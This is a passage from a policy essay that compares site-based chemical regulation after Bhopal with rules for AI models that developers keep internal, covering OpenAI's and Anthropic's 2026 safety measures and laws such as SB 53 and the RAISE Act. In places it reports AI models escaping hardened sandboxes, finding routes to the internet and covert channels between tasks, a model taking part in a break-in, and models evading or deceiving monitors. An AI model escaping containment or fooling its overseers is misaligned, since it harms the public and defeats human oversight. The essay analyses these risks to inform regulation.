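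OpenAI is also adding more safety material to the earliest stage of training, including examples about unauthorised access and harm to outsiders. It plans to filter out machine-written training text that might teach bad behaviour, which is a different aim from filtering out dangerous knowledge. Its alignment tests will cover models that only staff use and models used mainly to train other models. Testing these models fills an important gap because they are the closest counterparts to chemical intermediates. OpenAI has not yet shown how much these measures reduce bad behaviour.

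On 23 October OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes offline environments for training and testing. The company had used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. They found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better for OpenAI to find such gaps than for Hugging Face to. But a barrier still protects less well than not having the hazard, because the next model may find a gap that these missed.

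That day, OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and internal use of its most advanced models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that the company now bars internet access during frontier model training.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a different set of measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices its builders make, and that stopping development is neither possible nor desirable.

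Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around the weights. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.

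By the standards of chemical engineering, Anthropic's timing is good. It is working on storage before it has any new models to store, whereas OpenAI had to improve its defences around models that already existed.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to make sure safety measures keep up with development. The pause is the same kind of precaution as withholding Claude Mythos Preview and has the same limits. For one frontier model, Anthropic also limited use by its own staff. Amodei, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), says this gave the company time to continue testing and strengthen its monitoring.

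The other new measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this an experiment, in wording that Häggström (2026) quotes in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Staff can still use the model for other work, including safety research. In effect, Anthropic uses an older model for two weeks in the work where a new one could do most to speed up the next.

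Some of Anthropic's controls were older. Fortune reported in September that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. The company had also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and built a monitor that ends a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says the model behind this figure probably understates the delay slightly. Even three days is only about 7% of the six weeks.

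The figure is so low partly because Anthropic's staff can still run experiments and look for better methods, which Anthropic regards as the main source of recent progress. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post also suggests that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily check this. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

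Lifland expects more from the waiting period, provided that Anthropic keeps it up.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as a law | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months before the same two milestones |

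Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the wait applies to each new AI model in turn, but it is short because researchers can keep working with the previous one, which is only slightly worse. This result doesn't independently support Lifland's because both come from the same forecasting model, and that model's uncertainty is very wide.

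Häggström, who thinks AI companies should stop altogether, considers 14 days so inadequate that he can hardly find words for it. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extreme capabilities. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, which is not much time to solve problems that researchers have worked on for years.

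Anthropic, though, also wanted the six-week pretraining delay so that it could improve its security before it had a new model to steal. If it uses the time well, the delay could be worthwhile even if it barely changes when models with dangerous capabilities appear. Lifland's estimate is therefore stronger evidence against the delay as a way to slow AI than as a security measure.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He would limit the computing power companies spend on AI research, while Amodei prefers to block training or deployment until safeguards catch up, because that gives companies a reason to improve them. If Lifland is right that safety needs many years, a six-week delay or a 60-day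 wait would be far too short.

### Which measures shrink the hazard

A measure reduces the hazard if it removes dangerous capability from what a company holds or makes the model itself less prone to cause harm. Other measures control the hazard or delay its growth.

| Measure in 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|
| OpenAI locks away weights and removes copies | Controls it, since a complete model remains |
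| OpenAI stops using the research models | Controls it for as long as the stop lasts |
| OpenAI removes a shared service and bars the internet | Controls it by closing routes to outsiders |
| Both companies extend monitoring | Controls it, if the monitors work and staff respond |
| OpenAI adds alignment training earlier | May shrink it, though nobody knows how much |
| OpenAI holds some large training runs | Postpones its growth |
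| Anthropic delays pretraining | Postpones its growth, and allows time for better controls |
| Anthropic pauses general release | Controls misuse by customers only |
| Anthropic limits staff use of one model | Controls it during testing |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a model for capabilities research | Postpones its growth slightly |

Someone could reasonably put the internet ban in a different category, much as engineers disagree about how to classify strong pressure vessels. The ban addresses the route the July attack took to reach outsiders, and it may have done more for public safety than anything else in the table. But it doesn't change the weights, so anyone who stole them could run the model online.

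Nothing here compares with an 80% cut in stored MIC. Controls can be very effective, so this isn't necessarily a criticism of the two companies. But controls need constant upkeep, and those at the Bhopal plant did not get it.

Measures to reduce AI risk can also move it elsewhere. If one cautious company slows down, a less careful rival may reach the same capabilities first. Without the strongest models, OpenAI would lose its best tool for finding holes in its own barriers, and Glasswing's partners would lose a way to find old flaws in their software. These drawbacks are the AI equivalents of the wastewater at Institute, and developers have an obvious interest in how much weight they are given.

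Deleting the weights would certainly reduce the stock, at least until someone trained a similar model. It is physically much easier than disposing of 40 tonnes of MIC. But the company would lose an expensive asset and, after an incident, some of the evidence about what went wrong. It would also have to find every copy. On 29 July, six days after reporting that it had shut down the whole family of research models, OpenAI found another version still running.

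## What regulators and the public can see before anything is sold

The same factory made the pesticide carbaryl and methyl isocyanate (MIC), but American law treats the two differently. A company can't sell a pesticide in the United States until it has registered the product with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviews its toxicity and approves its label. This is product law, which applies because the product will be sold. After Bhopal, Congress added site law, which applies because of what a plant holds, so a plant with a full tank of MIC has to comply even if it never sells any.

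AI law grew mostly out of product law, so it could easily miss models that nobody sells.

### Rules that count pounds

Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986, partly because of Bhopal and an accident at Institute. The National Research Council recounts that the Institute plant released aldicarb oxime in 1985, shortly after restarting production, and about 100 people went to hospital. Aldicarb oxime is also an intermediate, which the plant combined with MIC to make aldicarb.

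Under the act, plant operators report their stocks of hazardous chemicals to state and local officials and to the fire department. They must also tell officials about any significant release. Local committees use the information to plan for emergencies. A company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret needs EPA's approval.

Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 led to two more rules. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued its process safety management standard in 1992. It requires companies to analyse what could go wrong, review new equipment before starting it up, begin investigating a serious incident or near miss within 48 hours, and audit themselves every three years. EPA's risk management rule requires companies to submit a plan, including a worst-case calculation, and resubmit it every five years. The amendments also created an independent federal board to investigate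 chemical accidents.

The EU's Seveso directives are named after the 1976 accident in Italy. The first dates from 1982, and European governments tightened it after Bhopal in 1984. Under the current directive, from 2012, companies must count the dangerous substances a site holds, those it is expected to hold, and any that could form if a process ran out of control. Companies whose sites have larger amounts must write a safety report and give the public information about the danger.

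The official lists attached to these rules each set a threshold for MIC. The 41 tonnes in Tank 610 at Bhopal would have exceeded every threshold many times over.

| Rule | Amount of MIC that triggers it | Contents of tank 610 compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's process safety standard | 250 pounds | About 360 times as much |
| Seveso directive, stricter tier | 150 kilograms (330 pounds) | About 270 times |
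| Right-to-know act, emergency planning and stock reports | 500 pounds | About 180 times |
| EPA's risk management rule | 10,000 pounds | About 9 times |

A leak of just 10 pounds in a day also requires an immediate report, whether or not it hurts anyone.

Thresholds like these give a company a reason to hold less of a chemical, because a plant that stays below the limit avoids the paperwork. They also apply whether or not people agree on how likely an accident is.

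### Why REACH is easier on intermediates

REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, requires companies to register any substance they make or import in amounts of a tonne or more a year. Its requirements for intermediates are more lenient, depending on how well the company contains them.

If an intermediate never leaves the reaction equipment and the pipes between vessels, REACH doesn't apply to it. Methylcarbamoyl chloride at Bhopal would have been exempt, and so would the MIC in DuPont's process. Storage tanks don't count as reaction equipment, so the MIC at Bhopal would have needed registration. The MIC that Institute shipped to customers would have needed it too. A company that keeps such a substance under "strictly controlled conditions" can generally register it with the data it already has. These conditions require rigorous physical containment throughout the substance's life, trained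 staff, and set procedures for cleaning and maintenance. A company that transports more than 1,000 tonnes a year must add some basic test results.

This is reasonable for everyday exposure, since people don't breathe in a chemical that stays in a sealed pipe. It does little about a burst tank, which is why Europe also has the Seveso directive. A tank of MIC could qualify for the lighter REACH registration and still fall under the stricter Seveso tier. An AI company could likewise argue that a well-contained internal model needs less paperwork than a product, but that argument is much weaker without a second law that covers what the company holds.

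### Rules for products still in development

Some American rules apply before a sale, and Apollo's researchers surveyed them in 2025 as possible precedents for AI. A company that makes small amounts of a new chemical purely for research doesn't have to notify EPA, but it must assess the health risks and warn anyone who might be exposed. To try the chemical on a test market, the company needs an exemption, which requires it to show that the trial poses no unreasonable risk and to state the maximum quantity and number of people who may receive it or be exposed to it. A new pesticide needs an experimental use permit, and EPA can refuse one if the earlier toxicity data are inadequate.

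The test-market and pesticide rules concern future products, so they are a better precedent for a limited release such as Project Glasswing than for a model that a company keeps as an internal tool. EPA's ordinary notice for a new chemical can also cover a new intermediate, but it concerns whether a company may start making the substance, not how much of it the company stores near a town.

Apollo's survey also covered dangerous germs and toxins, whose regulation is closer to site law. Nobody in the United States may possess Ebola virus for any purpose without a federal certificate. Applicants must submit plans for security, safe handling, inventory control and emergencies.

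### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act applies to AI systems when a company places them on the market or puts them into service. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", which seems to cover use by a developer's own staff. For general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, the Act mentions only placing them on the market.

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that this gap is mostly harmless. A company that uses a model internally usually connects it to tools and data, which turns it into a system. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* reads the Act the same way but relies on Apollo's analysis, so the two readings are not independent.

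However, the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It adds that models with "systemic risk" should always meet their obligations. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so the leading companies' internal models are probably covered. But a recital only guides interpretation, and Apollo Research itself calls the matter an open question.

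There are two exceptions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Apollo reads this narrowly, borrowing REACH's distinction between laboratory-scale science and research that leads to a product. On this reading, a model trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it would be exempt, but one that writes code for the next commercial model would not. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes into service. This second exception matters more for the hacking tests of 2026, because a company could argue that the Act didn't yet apply to an unreleased model under test.

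The notification duty in Article 52 of the Act comes close to site law. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk threshold or the company learns that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, they may have to notify the Commission before the model is finished. It is unclear whether the duty covers a model that a company never means to sell.

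The code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to manage severe risks throughout a model's life, including development. They send the Commission's AI Office a general safety framework, and a detailed report on each model when they place it on the market. If a model stays internal, the office therefore sees mainly the framework. Incident reports are faster and more specific. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

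### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which shares much of SB 53's wording, both explicitly cover internal use. SB 53 is in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both laws define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Most duties apply to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it releases the model.

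Other provisions do apply to unreleased models. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Every three months, it must also send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. In New York, it goes to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any change to the schedule.

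Companies have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both states allow only 24 hours.

SB 53 defines such an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Otherwise, the incident has to involve either a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception clause could apply, and that would be arguable, so SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. A chemical company, by contrast, has to report a leak of ten pounds of MIC even if it harms nobody.

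| Rule | Does internal use count? | What the state learns | Who learns it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably, except for pure science | That a model has crossed, or will cross, 10²⁵ operations | European Commission, within two weeks |
| EU code of practice | Yes, for models the Act covers | General framework and serious incidents, with model details at sale | AI Office, 2 to 15 days after an incident |
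| SB 53 | Yes, mainly for large developers | Summaries of internal risk, and critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services, every three months, and 15 days after an incident |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes, if the company develops or runs the model at least partly in New York | The same, plus who the developer is | Department of Financial Services, every three months, and 72 hours after an incident |

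The public learns much less than regulators do. California and New York both exempt the summaries and incident reports from their public records laws. California's emergency office will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents each year from January 2027, and New York's office will do the same from January 2028. Someone living near a chemical plant can find out which dangerous substances it stores, but the public can't read what a developer tells California about its internal models.

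### Changes in 2026 and the lack of a federal law

Illinois became the third state to pass such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026), the law requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and undergo independent audits every year. Neither California nor New York requires an audit.

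On 17 November, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration for large developers is already open. A proposed second version of the act would give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit computing power, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Scrutiny of development would be a real move towards site law.

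The federal government has left most of this to the states. When Pritzker signed Illinois's AI bill, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, which is deeper access than any state has. But the bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release outside the company, so the ban would do little to a company that kept its model internal. SB 53 allows for a later federal system by letting companies follow equivalent federal rules on incident reports instead of California's.

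### Three gaps in the rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a January 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT, finds three weaknesses in these laws. Companies can't always tell which internal models the laws cover, periodic assessments can't keep up with models that change constantly, and regulators don't know what the companies have. The later changes have not fully closed any of these gaps.

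Neither California's law nor New York's defines "extensively". A company whose engineers use a model every day is surely covered, but one that only tests it for a few weeks might not be. The revenue threshold is a bigger problem, because a company with nothing to sell, such as Safe Superintelligence, could have a very dangerous model without having to produce a framework or quarterly summaries, unless its affiliates had enough revenue. It would still have to report critical incidents, but both states fine only large developers for failing to do so.

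Most of the Claude models released in 2026 also fall below the computing threshold, so they don't count as frontier models if their computing totals include all later training.

**One-off assessment.** Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company gave it to partners. If a company reports every 91 days and starts using such a model at a random point between reports, the chance that no report falls within those 42 days is

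1 − 42 ÷ 91 ≈ 0.54

So more often than not, the state would receive no summary while the model was purely internal. The model may also change between reports, as engineers train it further or connect it to new tools. In all three jurisdictions, the developer largely decides which changes are big enough to require an update. The EU code at least gives examples, such as access to more tools.

OSHA's standard for chemical plants requires written procedures for every change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating methods, unless the plant is replacing a part with an equivalent one. Plants therefore assess these changes without waiting for the next audit. An AI developer could do the same whenever it gives an internal model access to the internet or to the code that trains its successor.

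SB 53 provides for summaries of the developer's own assessments, but not the test results behind them, and California has no independent way to check those assessments. New York's registration form, which a company has to file before developing a frontier model in the state, helps a little. It lists the developer's owners, offices and contacts, but not its models.

Employees may be the best source of information. California protects whistleblowers whose jobs involve handling the risk of critical incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. New York's act has no such protection. The fines are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and OpenAI took in that much about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York can fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

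### What developers could disclose

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fairly detailed list of disclosures. They would cover any model that does sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. Including models that customers can use is sensible, because GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale when it took part in the Hugging Face attack.

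They group the information under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** how the model relates to those on sale, how it scores on a few tests of AI research, where it is much stronger than public models, and what share of the company's internal computing it uses.
- **Use:** which jobs it does, whether it works unsupervised for minutes or days, and what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews.
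- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to make the model fool its monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company bans, roughly how many people have access, and what it will do if the model behaves worryingly.

Developers reasonably object that the first item could reveal a new model to competitors well before its release, and that news of one company moving much of its computing to internal research might push the others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving such details to auditors and regulators first, and publishing rounded figures or a delayed account. This would protect most secrets. Developers could still be embarrassed if a regulator found that a model was working for days without supervision, but disclosure is largely meant to reveal such practices.

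Security is a more serious objection. A detailed description of the monitoring could help a thief, or even the model itself, get around it. Here too the answer is to publish a general account and keep the details confidential. But secrecy also hides flaws from people who could help fix them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

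Chemical regulators have also had to require disclosure while protecting sensitive information. Under OSHA's standard, a company must share trade secrets with people who need them for safety work, but can require them to sign confidentiality agreements. In 1999 Congress restricted access to companies' worst-case calculations because it feared that terrorists would use them, though people could still read them in federal reading rooms. Neither measure removed the duty to report.

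Tests of AI research are slow and expensive to run well. Charnock and colleagues would require new results only at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They argue that the extra burden would be small because leading companies already run these tests on models they release. That argument is fair for large companies but less convincing for a small laboratory. Some of the tests are also already becoming too easy to show much.

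States could also exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use, as Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*. This would spare each state from building its own system but put more sensitive material in one place.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The law governing chemical sites partly supports this. OSHA lets a company choose which reaction to use but requires it to find its hazards, manage changes and investigate accidents, and EPA can inspect. Disclosure without these duties and inspections would be a much weaker system.

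### What could take the place of pounds

No AI rule yet works fully like site law. New York's registration applies before development, so it comes closest in timing, while the EU's two-week notice is closest in content because it concerns a particular model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both include "storage" in their definitions of catastrophic risk, but the quarterly summaries cover only internal use. An unused model stored on a server could therefore be missing from them, although the company must still describe how it protects the weights.

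Training operations are the obvious substitute for pounds as the unit for a threshold on AI models. A company knows the figure in advance, and an auditor can check it against records of chip use. But any fixed threshold weakens as training methods improve. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations and training efficiency tripled every year, after two years a model trained just under the limit would match one that had needed nine times the limit at the start.

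*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* suggests two alternatives. One is the total computing used to run a model, which is hard to manipulate and limits how much a company can do with the model before the rules apply. It would miss weights that nobody runs, which could still attract thieves. The other is how the company uses the model, such as whether it relies on the model's work or gives it access to sensitive systems. This is closer to the danger, but regulators would have to rely largely on what the company tells them.

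A measure based on capability, without regard to revenue, would probably work best. The law could list a few dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended test network, and require a report within days once any version of a model can do one of them with its safeguards off. The number of operations used in training would serve as an early warning, so that companies knew which models to test. Stricter duties could follow if the company ran many copies at once or connected them to the internet, much as they do for larger stocks under the Seveso directive.

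A rule based on a model's abilities would be harder to enforce than one based on pounds of a chemical, because tests can underestimate what a model can do. An inspector can read the level in a tank without starting up the plant, but someone has to run a model to check its abilities. The rule would therefore have to give qualified outsiders the right to test unreleased models, which no law now in force does.
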